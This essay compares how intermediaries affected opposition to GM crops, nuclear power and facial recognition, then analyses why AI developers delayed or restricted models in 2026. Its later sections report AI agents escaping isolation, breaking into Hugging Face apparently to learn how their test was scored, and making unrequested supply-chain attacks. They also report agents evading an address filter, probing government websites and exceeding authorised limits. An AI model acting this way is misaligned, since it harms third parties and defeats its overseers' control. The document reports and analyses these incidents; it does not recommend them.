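Some people suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic for its politics. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic had sued over what it called unlawful retaliation. NewsGhana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models* reports that in April an appeals court refused to suspend the label, while another judge blocked a wider ban on government use of Claude. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, denied that the export order was related to the Pentagon dispute (Fortune).

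The request to OpenAI is evidence against a purely political explanation. Altman was on much better terms with the administration than Amodei was, and sat next to Trump at the G7 summit on 17 June. Eight days later, news broke that officials had asked him to limit GPT-5.6. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an ultimatum after it had launched, and bad relations may have contributed to the difference. A US official told Axios that Anthropic eventually understood it had to be on the same side as the government to succeed.

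Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) asked for a transparent, fair legal process based on technical facts, and said that the directive met none of these standards. Without published criteria, a developer can't tell how safe a model has to be to avoid government intervention. It may then decide that lobbying the White House would protect its next launch better than improving the model's safeguards.

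## When several intermediaries acted together: GM crops, nuclear power and facial recognition

Opponents of a technology usually work through several intermediaries. They brief reporters, write to shareholders, lobby councils and picket shops, often in the same month. Suppose, hypothetically, that a retailer, a regulator and a city council each have a 10% chance of acting against a product. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one acts is about 27%. If all three would act only in response to the same scandal, the chance is just 10%, but they would all act together. Losing its shops, its permit and its public customers at once may end a product that could have withstood the loss of one retailer.

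Campaigners against genetically modified crops, nuclear power and facial recognition all worked through several intermediaries, with different results. Opponents of genetically modified crops helped keep new ones out of Europe for more than five years. Anti-nuclear campaigners stopped reactors in some countries but hardly slowed them in others. Campaigners against facial recognition persuaded three large companies to stop selling it to American police, but smaller competitors kept selling it.

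### GM crops in Europe

A genetically modified (GM) crop carries genes that scientists have added or altered, for instance to help it survive a weedkiller or poison the insects that eat it. European campaigners had questioned these crops since the 1980s, but few voters or politicians took notice. In *Go Mobilize* (2023), Charlie Harrison, who has also taken part in protests against AI, describes how this changed within about three years. GM crops reached Europe in 1996, during the scare over mad cow disease, and in February 1997 news broke that scientists had cloned a sheep. Newspapers became more hostile to GM food, although neither the disease nor the sheep had anything to do with its safety. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

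Campaigners acted first, and in 1997 some national governments banned GM crops that the European Union had already approved. Friends of the Earth meanwhile leafleted supermarkets. In March 1998 Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, dropped GM ingredients, but the larger chains waited another year. In February 1999 British newspapers ran weeks of stories about "Frankenstein food". By the end of April, Tesco and the British businesses of Unilever and Nestlé had all promised to remove GM ingredients.

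A new GM crop needed EU approval, and national governments voted on it. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. They held 30 of the 87 votes in the Council, and 26 were enough to prevent a decision. The European Commission could legally have approved the crops itself after such a deadlock, but it chose not to. The resulting halt in approvals became known as a de facto moratorium because no law had declared one.

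Harrison dates the moratorium from 1999 to 2002, while a World Trade Organization panel, ruling on a complaint by the United States, Canada and Argentina, found that it was in force from June 1999 to August 2003. A company waiting to sell a new crop would care most about the gap between approvals, which lasted about five and a half years, from October 1998 to May 2004.

Crops the EU had already approved stayed legal. Spanish farmers kept planting insect-resistant maize, and the EU kept importing GM soya for animal feed. But few new crops followed when approvals resumed. The German company BASF won permission to grow a GM potato in 2010 and gave up selling it in Europe two years later. In 2018, Europe had about 0.1 million hectares of GM crops and the United States had more than 70 million, according to Harrison.

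The five governments took the decisive action for the EU as a whole, but supermarkets took it in Britain, since Tony Blair's government supported GM food and never banned it. Harrison warns against giving the supermarkets too much credit elsewhere, because they reinforced a trend that the national bans of 1997 had started.

### Why European food companies gave way

In *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, the sociologist Rachel Schurman (2004) argues that industry structure was a primary reason the movement against GM crops succeeded in Western Europe. She uses "structure" to mean how firms make money, how they are organised, and what they believe about their customers and themselves. She thinks researchers pay too much attention to governments when they explain why protests succeed.

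Monsanto, which developed many of the crops, had little to fear from shoppers because it sold seed to farmers. Supermarkets were much more exposed. A few chains sold most of Britain's groceries, and a large share of those groceries carried the chains' own names. Shoppers who came to distrust an own-brand pizza might take their whole weekly shop to a competitor. Removing GM soya from the pizza cost little, because suppliers could still find conventional soya. In the decision rule, the supermarket therefore had a small *m* and a large *S*. Once one chain advertised itself as free of GM food, every other chain had more to lose by waiting.

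From 1996 Sainsbury's and Safeway sold a clearly labelled purée made from GM tomatoes. It was cheaper than the ordinary kind and sold well at first. Both chains had withdrawn it by the end of 1999, although shoppers had not stopped buying it. The chains seem to have responded to what they expected customers to do, and a wrong guess would have done them little harm.

Outside pressure can also change who has influence inside a company. *From Streets to Suites* examines how an earlier German movement against biotechnology affected pharmaceutical firms. Protest weakened the executives who championed the technology, divided the leadership and made investments look less certain. Some firms moved investment away from biotechnology projects in Germany, and whether they did depended on how they made decisions. Employees who object to a product may therefore be more persuasive when people outside the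 company are protesting against it too.

### Why the same protest achieved less in the United States

American campaigners used many of the same arguments, but Schurman and Munro (2009), in *Targeting capital*, conclude that they had a negligible impact, while the British movement effectively closed its country's market for GM food. They attribute the difference to the food supply chain. American grocery retail was more fragmented and relied more on national brands, so campaigners could not close the market by persuading a few retailers. By 1999 farmers were also growing GM soya on roughly half of American soya land, and grain companies mixed it with other soya, so a food company that wanted to avoid it would have had to pay for separate storage and transport.

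Thomas Bernauer and Erika Meins put more weight on politics in *Technological revolution meets policy and the market* (2003). In Europe, public outrage helped campaign groups organise, they could press their case at several levels of government, and their campaigns broke up the alliance of companies that had supported the technology. The United States had less outrage and centralised regulation, and its seed companies, food companies and farmers stayed united. These explanations are compatible, because a united industry is hard to split when none of its members can withdraw cheaply.

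Two failures by Monsanto support Schurman's argument, because both happened in North America, where regulators hadn't refused the crops. In the mid-1990s the company began selling American farmers a GM potato that resisted beetles. The farmers depended on a handful of buyers, including McDonald's suppliers and the makers of crisps and frozen chips. Around 1999 and 2000 the main buyers told farmers they didn't want GM potatoes, and in 2001 Monsanto stopped selling them. The potatoes had never covered more than about 4% of American potato land, and a new insecticide had given farmers another way to kill the beetles, so the buyers may only have made Monsanto withdraw them sooner.

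Monsanto also developed a wheat that survived its weedkiller Roundup. North American farmers export much of their wheat, and the Canadian Wheat Board reported that more than 80% of its customers wanted a guarantee that their purchases contained no Roundup-resistant wheat. Many of the farmers it was designed for then opposed it. Monsanto shelved the wheat in May 2004, before launching it, and also cited a decline in spring wheat planting. European and Japanese shoppers had thus influenced an American company's decision through wheat buyers and farmers. The world's first commercial GM wheat, from the Argentine company Bioceres, reached farmers about two decades after Monsanto had hoped to sell its own.

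### Nuclear power in four countries

The political scientist Herbert Kitschelt asked why similar movements against nuclear power had such different effects. *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) compares France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. He classified each country by how easily outsiders could get a hearing from parties, legislatures and officials, and by how well the government could carry out its policies.

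| Country | Access for outsiders | Government's capacity to carry out its plans | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Open | Strong | The government changed its nuclear policy |
| United States | Open | Weak | Opponents won changes in procedure and delayed many plants |
| West Germany | Closed | Weak | Opponents delayed plants through protest and the courts |
| France | Closed | Strong | The government built most of what it had planned |

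On this account, opponents can easily block a weak government's projects but struggle to change its policy. American opponents could hold up a reactor at a licensing hearing, in court or in a state legislature. They couldn't get a national decision to give up nuclear power, because no single body could make and enforce one. French opponents protested on a large scale, but the state owned the electricity company and had few partners who could refuse to cooperate.

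Four countries are a very small sample for a theory with two explanatory factors. Felix Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, tested it on 18 countries for the period before the 1986 Chernobyl accident. He measured the share of each country's planned and existing reactors that it never completed or had to abandon. This is fairer than counting reactors, because a country with ambitious plans may build many and still cancel more. Switzerland got 37% of its electricity from nuclear power and Canada 12%, yet Kolb judges the Swiss opponents far more successful.

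The strength of the protest movement had no significant relationship with the result. Disagreement among political leaders had the closest relationship, followed by public opinion. Political openness, as Kitschelt defined it, made no significant difference across all 18 countries, but it did once Kolb left out Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, where campaigners only had to prevent a first reactor from being built. Kolb's explanation is that governments give up a plan easily before they have spent much on it but resist afterwards, when opponents need courts, local governments or referendums to obstruct them.

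These are correlations among 18 countries, and several of the factors tend to occur together. Kolb also classifies some countries differently from Kitschelt. He counts West Germany among the most open, largely because his index includes federalism and strong courts. Still, a later comparison, *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, also finds that neither critical public opinion nor large protests are enough to change policy. Kolb expects public opinion to matter when voters care strongly about an issue and politicians are divided over it. That helps explain why an unpopular technology can go ahead for years in a country whose main parties support it.

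### Shoreham

The Shoreham plant on Long Island, New York, is an example of the obstruction Kitschelt describes. The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) proposed it in April 1965 at a cost of $65 million to $75 million. According to the New York State Comptroller's *Disposition of the Shoreham Nuclear Power Plant* (1996), the final cost was $5.6 billion. LILCO finished most of the construction in 1983 but never sold electricity from the plant.

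Residents and campaign groups had objected for years, but the local government was the first intermediary with any power over the launch to act. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plans for evacuating the area around a reactor and expected local officials to help. In 1983 the legislature of Suffolk County, where the plant stood, voted 15 to 1 that nobody could evacuate the county safely, as Newsday's *Nuclear plants not clean energy* recounts. The county withdrew from the planning. It had no authority over reactor safety, but it controlled police and roads that LILCO needed for its evacuation plan.

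LILCO tried to proceed without the county's cooperation. In August 1985 it ran the reactor at low power, which contaminated the plant and made closing it more expensive. A month later Hurricane Gloria cut off the island's electricity, and customers blamed the company for slow repairs. The Chernobyl accident followed in April 1986. That July the state legislature created the Long Island Power Authority, which could close Shoreham and could take over LILCO if doing so would not raise electricity prices.

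The county's refusal eventually stopped being an obstacle. Federal officials approved LILCO's evacuation plan after testing it without the county, and in October 1987 the commission dropped its requirement for local participation. The Los Angeles Times' *N.Y. A-Plant Is Abandoned Before Opening* reported that the state then stepped up its efforts to close the plant. According to Time, the state prepared a $7.8 billion bid for all of LILCO. In May 1988 Governor Mario Cuomo and LILCO agreed that the state would buy the plant for $1 and let the company raise its prices.

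That agreement, completed in 1989, was decisive. The commission granted a full operating licence in April that year, after LILCO had already promised never to use it. Richard Kessel, a consumer advocate who later ran the power authority, told the Long Island Press that the plant would have operated commercially if the state hadn't made the deal. Kessel was involved in the events and had some reason to stress the state's role, but the granting of the licence supports his account. Suffolk County had delayed the plant long enough for the state to cancel it.

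The state utility regulator made LILCO's shareholders absorb the $1.4 billion of the reactor's cost that it blamed on management errors, and left customers to pay the other $4.2 billion. In 1994 the average household paid an extra $424 for a plant it had never used. A local politician could oppose the reactor without asking voters to choose between safety and a lower bill, because most of the money had been spent whether or not the reactor ran.

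### Protest, falling demand and rising costs

The American nuclear industry was already in trouble, so Shoreham doesn't show that protesters stopped it. Electricity use had grown by about 7% a year before the 1973 oil crisis but much more slowly afterwards, so utilities needed fewer plants. High interest rates made a reactor that took ten years to build very expensive. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and had cancelled dozens before Three Mile Island.

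Shoreham's estimated cost had already risen to $560 million in 1973, when LILCO got its construction permit and ten years before the county withdrew. Part of the rise came from the company's choice of a larger reactor. LILCO blamed most of the later increase on changing federal rules, to which public fear may have contributed. But the county's refusal added to the cost once the plant was nearly ready, because LILCO was paying interest on a reactor that earned nothing. Interest and other borrowing costs made up about $2 billion of the total.

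High construction costs can't by themselves explain why a finished plant never opened. LILCO had already spent the money, and leaving the reactor idle would recover none of it. But the costs mattered politically because they turned customers with no strong views on radiation against the company. Austria is a clearer case of public opposition keeping a finished plant closed. It had completed its first reactor, at Zwentendorf, before voters rejected nuclear power by 50.5% to 49.5% in a 1978 referendum, and the reactor never opened.

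The effect of protest is much harder to judge for planned reactors that were never built. France cut its programme slightly in 1981, which Kolb attributes to an expected surplus of electricity. His measure only partly solves this problem. It counts a reactor that ran and then closed for purely economic reasons as built, but it seems to count a planned reactor that never opened as a loss even if weak demand was the cause.

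Dependence on imported energy is another possible explanation, but across Kolb's 18 countries it was not significantly related to how much of each nuclear programme survived. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* suggests that countries with their own gas or oil, such as the Netherlands, were freer to listen to opponents. This is plausible for the Dutch, who repeatedly postponed three planned reactors.

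### Facial recognition, from research to city bans

Facial recognition software compares a face in a photograph or video with faces in a database. Like an AI model, it is easy to copy, and it doesn't need a reactor, as nuclear power does, or a field, as GM crops do. In the United States, no federal agency had to approve it before police began using it.

Researchers acted first. In February 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, which tested how accurately commercial software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii classified faces as male or female in 1,270 photographs of politicians. The software misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. *Gender Shades* didn't test whether the software could identify people, but it raised the question of what happened when police used similar software to look for suspects.

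Publishing the companies' names led them to improve. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test, all three had sharply reduced their errors, while Amazon, which the first test had left out, misclassified 31% of darker-skinned women. Better software didn't satisfy opponents, many of whom thought accurate surveillance would be worse.

In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) revealed that Amazon was selling its facial recognition software, Rekognition, to police. The next month, soon after Google's staff had won their campaign over Project Maven, Amazon employees wrote to the chief executive, Jeff Bezos, asking him to stop the sales, but he didn't agree. In July the ACLU ran photographs of every member of Congress through Rekognition, which wrongly matched 28 of them with police mugshots. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the threshold for a match too low. In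 December Google announced that it wouldn't sell general-purpose facial recognition for the time being.

At Amazon's annual meeting on 22 May 2019, shareholders voted on two proposals about its facial recognition software. The first would have stopped sales to governments unless the board found, with independent evidence, that the product didn't threaten civil rights. It received 2.4% of the votes. The second, for an independent study of the risks, received 27.5%. Bezos controlled about 16% of the votes, too few to account for either defeat. Investors were much more willing to support a study, which would have cost Amazon very little, than to ask the company to give up sales.

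Eight days before Amazon's meeting, San Francisco's supervisors voted to ban city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. Somerville in Massachusetts and Oakland in California followed that summer, and Boston in June 2020. Cities could stop their own police from buying the software without a developer's permission, but each ban removed only one customer, and private companies in most of these cities could still use it.

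### The three pauses of June 2020

On 25 May 2020 a police officer in Minneapolis murdered George Floyd, and millions of Americans joined protests against police racism. Within three weeks, three companies had changed their policies on facial recognition.

- IBM told Congress on 8 June that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition or analysis software.
- Amazon announced on 10 June that police couldn't use Rekognition's facial recognition for a year. It made an exception for organisations that search for missing children and victims of trafficking.
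- Microsoft said on 11 June that it would not sell the technology to American police departments until Congress had passed a law on it that respected human rights.

No intermediary forced the companies to make the decisive moves. But after two years of research, staff letters and city bans, they knew which product to give up when they wanted to respond to the protests. They may also have expected a law. On the day of IBM's announcement, House Democrats introduced a police reform bill with limits on facial recognition. Amazon said that its one-year pause might give Congress time to act. Without Floyd's murder, Amazon would probably have kept selling, since it had resisted its staff, its critics and a shareholder campaign until then.

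IBM, Microsoft and Amazon gave up little money by declining to sell facial recognition to police. IBM had a small share of the market, and Microsoft said that it wasn't selling the technology to police departments anyway. Amazon's best-known police customer, the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, was paying less than $10 a month for its searches. Facebook made a similar concession when it paused Instagram Kids, also a sensitive use that earned it little.

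Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in May 2021. In January 2024 the news site FedScoop reported that the Justice Department had listed an FBI project that used Rekognition to search images and video, although the listing didn't show that the FBI was matching faces. Microsoft's promise covered police departments but not federal agencies. In 2024 the company also barred American police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. IBM stayed out of the general market, but in 2023 journalists revealed that it had signed a roughly £55 million contract with the British government for a biometric system that would include facial matching. IBM said the contract was consistent with its promise, which had ruled out general-purpose products and mass surveillance.

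American police could buy from other companies throughout, since NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI all stayed in the market. Clearview had copied more than 3 billion photographs from websites and social media, and the *New York Times* reported in January 2020 that over 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its product in the previous year. The main limits on Clearview came later, from an Illinois privacy law. In a 2022 settlement with the ACLU, the company agreed not to sell its database to most private businesses nationwide, but most police forces could still use it.

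City bans narrowed the use of facial recognition but didn't stop its spread. New Orleans relaxed its 2020 ban in 2022. The *Washington Post* found in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring forces to run searches that their own cities didn't allow.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Intermediaries, in order | Decisive move | Lever | Effect and delay | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
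| GM crops in Europe | Campaigners, some governments, newspapers, supermarkets, then a bloc of five governments | The five governments blocked approvals, and in Britain supermarkets removed ingredients | Veto and lost customers | No new approvals for about five and a half years | High, since farmers still grew very little in 2018 |
| Shoreham | Residents, the county, then the state | The state bought the plant | Refused cooperation, then purchase | Delayed for about six years, then cancelled | Permanent |
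| Facial recognition for American police | Researchers, campaigners, employees, shareholders, cities, then the companies themselves | Three companies stopped selling to police | Reputation and the prospect of a law | Sales narrowed, with no delay at competing firms | Mixed, since Amazon's pause continued but some city bans weakened |

With GM crops and nuclear power, someone could withhold something the company couldn't easily replace, such as a permit, shelf space or an evacuation plan. Reporters and campaigners made those refusals more popular, but they couldn't have kept a reactor shut by themselves. Opponents of facial recognition used at least as many routes but never found anyone who could block all the sellers. Visa and Mastercard also had more force when they left Libra than most of the protests against facial recognition did, because a payment system needs payment companies.

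### The controversies that people remember

All three cases are famous partly because opponents won something. Readers who know only such cases will overestimate how often protest works. Suppose that 100 technologies meet serious opposition and that opponents stop or delay 10 of them. If historians write about 8 of those 10 but only 9 of the 90 that opponents failed to stop or delay, a reader finds 17 cases and a success rate of 47%, although the true rate is 10%.

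Kolb found this bias in research on nuclear power. Most comparisons covered four or fewer countries, nearly always from among France, West Germany, Sweden and the United States, where the conflict was most intense. Researchers rarely compared countries with quieter disputes, such as Belgium, Canada and Japan. In Kolb's wider sample, opponents failed in all three, and in France and Britain.

In *Efficacy of AI Activism*, written to help campaigners choose their methods, Harrison (2023) looked for technologies that protest might have restrained and spent only a few hours on each. He estimated that protest raised the probability of Europe's GM moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points and that of Germany's nuclear phase-out by 10 to 30. These are guesses that can't be checked, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the protests. Because he chose cases in which protest might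 have worked, his estimates also don't show how often it does.

*Consumer Activism, EU Institutions and Global Markets* calls the European victory over GM crops a rare achievement in EU policymaking and attributes it to peculiar circumstances. Comparing successes and failures within the same controversy, as with British and American food companies or Swedish and French reactors, partly corrects for relying on such unusual cases. The opposition and the technology are then fairly similar, so the different results are better evidence of the intermediaries' influence. These comparisons still leave out technologies whose opponents attracted too little attention to be studied.

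### How AI differs

Opponents of a reactor or a crop had a site to contest. Suffolk County mattered because the reactor stood there. Campaigners against GM crops could dig up test fields, and the number of European field trials fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002, although the moratorium must also have discouraged some trials. A finished AI model isn't tied to one place, so a city council can't stop it the way Cambridge stopped recombinant DNA experiments.

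Prior approval also changes who benefits when officials do nothing. LILCO couldn't sell electricity from its nuclear plant until a federal agency approved it, and Monsanto couldn't sell a new seed in Europe until enough governments agreed, so a quarrel or a missed deadline kept the product off the market. A frontier developer can usually release a model unless an official blocks it, so a quarrel between agencies leaves the model available.

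Europe's food companies and America's potato processors were also easy for campaigners to identify and name publicly. The nearest equivalents for a frontier developer are its large customers and the cloud companies that resell its models, but it also sells directly to millions of people. A supermarket could replace GM soya with ordinary soya and still sell the same pizza, while a software company that refuses the best available model may end up with a worse product than its competitors.

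The most important difference between AI and GM crops or nuclear power is probably how quickly AI models can be copied. Seed takes a season to multiply and a reactor takes years to build, so opponents who lost one decision often had time to contest the next. Even slow copying can be hard to reverse. In 2000, tests of taco shells in the United States found StarLink, a GM maize that regulators had approved only for animals. Farmers had planted it on less than 1% of the country's maize land, but traces still turned up in grain years after its maker withdrew it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy them around the world within hours.

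## Delays that developers chose in 2026, and what moved them

Monsanto shelved its wheat and Amazon stopped selling facial recognition to police without an order from any authority. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta made comparable decisions about AI models between April and November 2026, when they restricted or postponed releases, shelved one and put off training, although no official had told them to. Pollsters found widespread worry about AI in the same months, but that worry may not have caused the delays. AI agents also broke into real companies during this period, models got much better at hacking, and Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, and any of these might explain a delay just as well.

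### Telling one cause from another

A company may delay a release for several reasons at once. It may have had a security incident, or its safety framework may call for stronger safeguards. The model may be disappointing, or the company may be short of computing power. The company may also want publicity, fear regulation or be giving way to public pressure.

An event can explain a delay only if it happened before the company made the decision, which is often weeks before the announcement. A company's stated reasons are weaker evidence than timing, since almost any company would rather call itself careful than admit its model is bad. Those reasons count for more when lying could bring legal penalties, as in a prospectus, or when an insider or outside tester confirms them.

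Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety and poor quality are equally likely to have caused a delay. The company would cite safety 95% of the time if safety was the cause, and 80% of the time if quality was. If the company cites safety, the probability that safety was the cause rises only from 50% to 54%. If instead someone leaked a test in which the model attacked other people's computers, and such a leak were six times as likely when safety was the cause, the probability would rise from 50% to 86%.

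Evidence that public concern contributed to a particular delay could come from an executive who names it as a reason, or from an insider who describes a meeting where leaders discussed it. A delay soon after a hearing or a protest, with no other obvious trigger, would also be some evidence. General remarks about public trust are much weaker evidence, because executives make them whether or not they postpone anything.

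A company that delays releasing a finished model gives up sales immediately, while one that delays training may make up the lost time before its next launch.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a public release. It gave the model to about 150 organisations instead, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026). The public got no model of the same class until Fable 5 came out in June. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports Amodei's claim that the company held Mythos back for four months. Amodei was counting from February, about two months before the preview began.

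Outrage over AI break-ins can't have caused this restriction, because OpenAI's agents didn't attack Hugging Face until July, and outsiders only learned later that models from Google and Anthropic had broken into companies that spring.

A shortage of computing power is a more serious rival explanation, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic kept Mythos 5 restricted in June while releasing Fable 5 to the public. Amodei said in May that Anthropic's revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of about 80 times in the first quarter, when the company had planned capacity for growth of 10 times a year, according to the French site Clubic. A company that short of chips might prefer to serve 150 organisations instead of millions of people. But Mythos 5 and Fable 5 shared one underlying model, so they presumably needed about the same computing power to serve. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and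 fear of misuse explains why it stayed restricted.

Anthropic's safety framework explains less of the decision to hold back Mythos than it would have a year earlier. Semafor reported that in February the company dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Amodei said Anthropic had a lead of several months that spring. Holding Mythos back was therefore consistent with the framework, but the company's leaders still had to judge how large the lead was and whether the safeguards were good enough.

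A desire for publicity could also explain the delay, since saying that a security product is too powerful to sell is strong advertising. But Anthropic didn't need to wait until June to get headlines. The model also alarmed the government, which suggests that the danger was not just marketing, and that alarm later contributed to the suspension of Fable 5. Officials approved a list of organisations that could receive Mythos, but Anthropic itself seems to have chosen to withhold it from everyone else.

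### OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July, during a test of their hacking ability. The agents used stolen login details and a previously unknown flaw in the company's servers, according to KTVU. METR, which investigated at OpenAI's invitation, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

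Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI worked that out on 20 July and told the public the next day.

OpenAI's first restrictions on training followed within weeks. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, would reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its tightened controls, according to Reuters. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of the reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, as it later explained in *Path to Astra*.

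The break-in and the framework both explain these decisions, and it isn't possible to tell from the evidence how much each mattered. OpenAI's agents had just escaped from a test, and OpenAI's framework requires safeguards at the Critical level even during development. Axios reported at the time that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules because of what had happened at Hugging Face. Poor quality is an unlikely explanation, because Astra was among the strongest models on the market when OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September.

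Senator Hawley didn't open his inquiry into the break-in until September, so it can't have caused the August pause. OpenAI may still have worried that the government would intervene. The Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June, and an agent that attacks a real company gives officials a better reason to act than a weak filter does.

Outsiders cannot identify any launch that the August pause delayed. Altman had said the pause would affect later models, and Astra came out 16 days after the announcement.

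### GPT-6 Astra without its full hacking ability

On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra at the Critical level for hacking, the first of its models to reach that level. Two days later it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations and planned to add paying ChatGPT users within days. The version it sold to the public refused advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking ability. OpenAI planned to widen that group through a programme called Daybreak.

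OpenAI narrowed this release much more than it postponed it, as the decision rule predicts.

An outside test supports OpenAI's account of the danger. The UK's AI Security Institute ran a pre-release version of Astra in a simulated network with OpenAI's filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other organisations install), although nobody had asked it to and the targets were out of bounds. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web.

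Fear of the government would explain these limits almost as well as the framework does. After the suspension of Fable 5 and the request to limit GPT-5.6, a company that wanted to avoid further intervention would also build the filters that OpenAI built. Only internal documents could show whether that fear or the framework mattered more.

### A second escape and a shelved launch

On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a filter on internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, according to the Press Trust of India. By 25 September it had also paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model, and tool use means letting it act through other software, such as a web browser. This pause went further than the August one because it also affected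 work with trained models. OpenAI resumed on 1 October.

The Associated Press instead connected the pause with incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites, which the company had disclosed only hours earlier. In both accounts, a failure to contain agents preceded the pause. The difference matters more for judging the government's role, because officials are more likely to punish a company whose agents have probed government websites than one whose agent has talked to a chatbot.

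Polls don't explain the timing well. The AP-NORC survey on the pace of AI development began on 24 September and ended after OpenAI had paused. Earlier polls had found similar worries, with no visible effect on the company's training.

Three days after the pause became public, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. KTVU reports that OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against this unauthorised behaviour.

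This is the year's clearest case of a developer giving up a planned launch of a frontier model. It also shows that safety problems can be hard to tell from quality problems. A business that lets an agent work in its accounts doesn't want the agent to open files without permission. OpenAI might therefore have held the model back to protect the public, to protect its customers or to avoid releasing a product they would complain about. The pause in running its most capable models may also have made an October launch impractical.

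Employees were probably the intermediary here, but the researchers who raised the concerns were reporting what they saw in tests.

### Meta's Muse

On 15 September, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. The example helped his argument, because a company that already delays models over such concerns seems to need no outside limits.

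A security problem is plausible, because Meta disclosed on 5 August that a Muse model had broken into another company during a test. But five days later Meta still published the weights of another model in the family, Muse Glimmer. Zuckerberg's statement is almost the only evidence about the delayed model. Poor performance would have been an equally good reason to delay it but a much worse one to announce, and no tester or insider has backed up his account as they did for the OpenAI models.

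### Amodei's case for slowing down

In September, three days before Zuckerberg spoke, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two things had convinced him to support slower development. The first was that AI progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

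He also explained why he had not wanted a pause in 2023, when others first proposed one. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers would have learned little about those dangers by studying them. By 2026, researchers could use an extra year or two to study models that did misbehave. On his argument, the right time to slow down depends on what the models can do and very little on how many people are worried.

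The essay proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each developer with access similar to an employee's. Second, democratic countries and their companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The essay announced no delay, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later.

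### What Anthropic postponed in November

Amodei (2026) said on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had gone further on its own. News reports disagreed about what it had postponed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) opened by describing a six-week delay to a public release, while *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) described a delay to training that left the current models on sale.

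Amodei's essay describes three separate decisions. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It also "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which are programs that detect and block requests for harmful help. That pause has no fixed end. The company had also limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Scripps News correctly treats the pretraining delay and the release pause as different measures.

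The pause in general releases can be reconciled with Anthropic's public release of Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November in two ways. Amodei gave no starting date, so the pause may have begun after that launch. He also wrote that the classifiers fell short of the standard that "more capable models" require, so the pause may apply only to models stronger than Fable 5.2. The report of 24 November that employees thought some unreleased models were too dangerous to release fits either explanation.

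### When Anthropic decided to wait

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, already said the company had chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights against theft. This is almost certainly the same delay that Anthropic later announced, so the decision came before the announcement.

Anthropic made the decision before the midterm elections of 3 November, before protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of its listing, and before the article about its frightened employees appeared, so none of these can have caused it. Johnson does, however, discuss the essay in the context of the voters' backlash.

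The stock listing is harder to dismiss as a motive for the delay, because Anthropic had been preparing for it since at least June. Its leaders may have wanted to look careful to investors, or to avoid a theft or an accident just after the sale. But the prospectus warned that such measures could slow Anthropic compared with its competitors, so a company that only wanted to raise its share price would have had little reason to add a delay to them.

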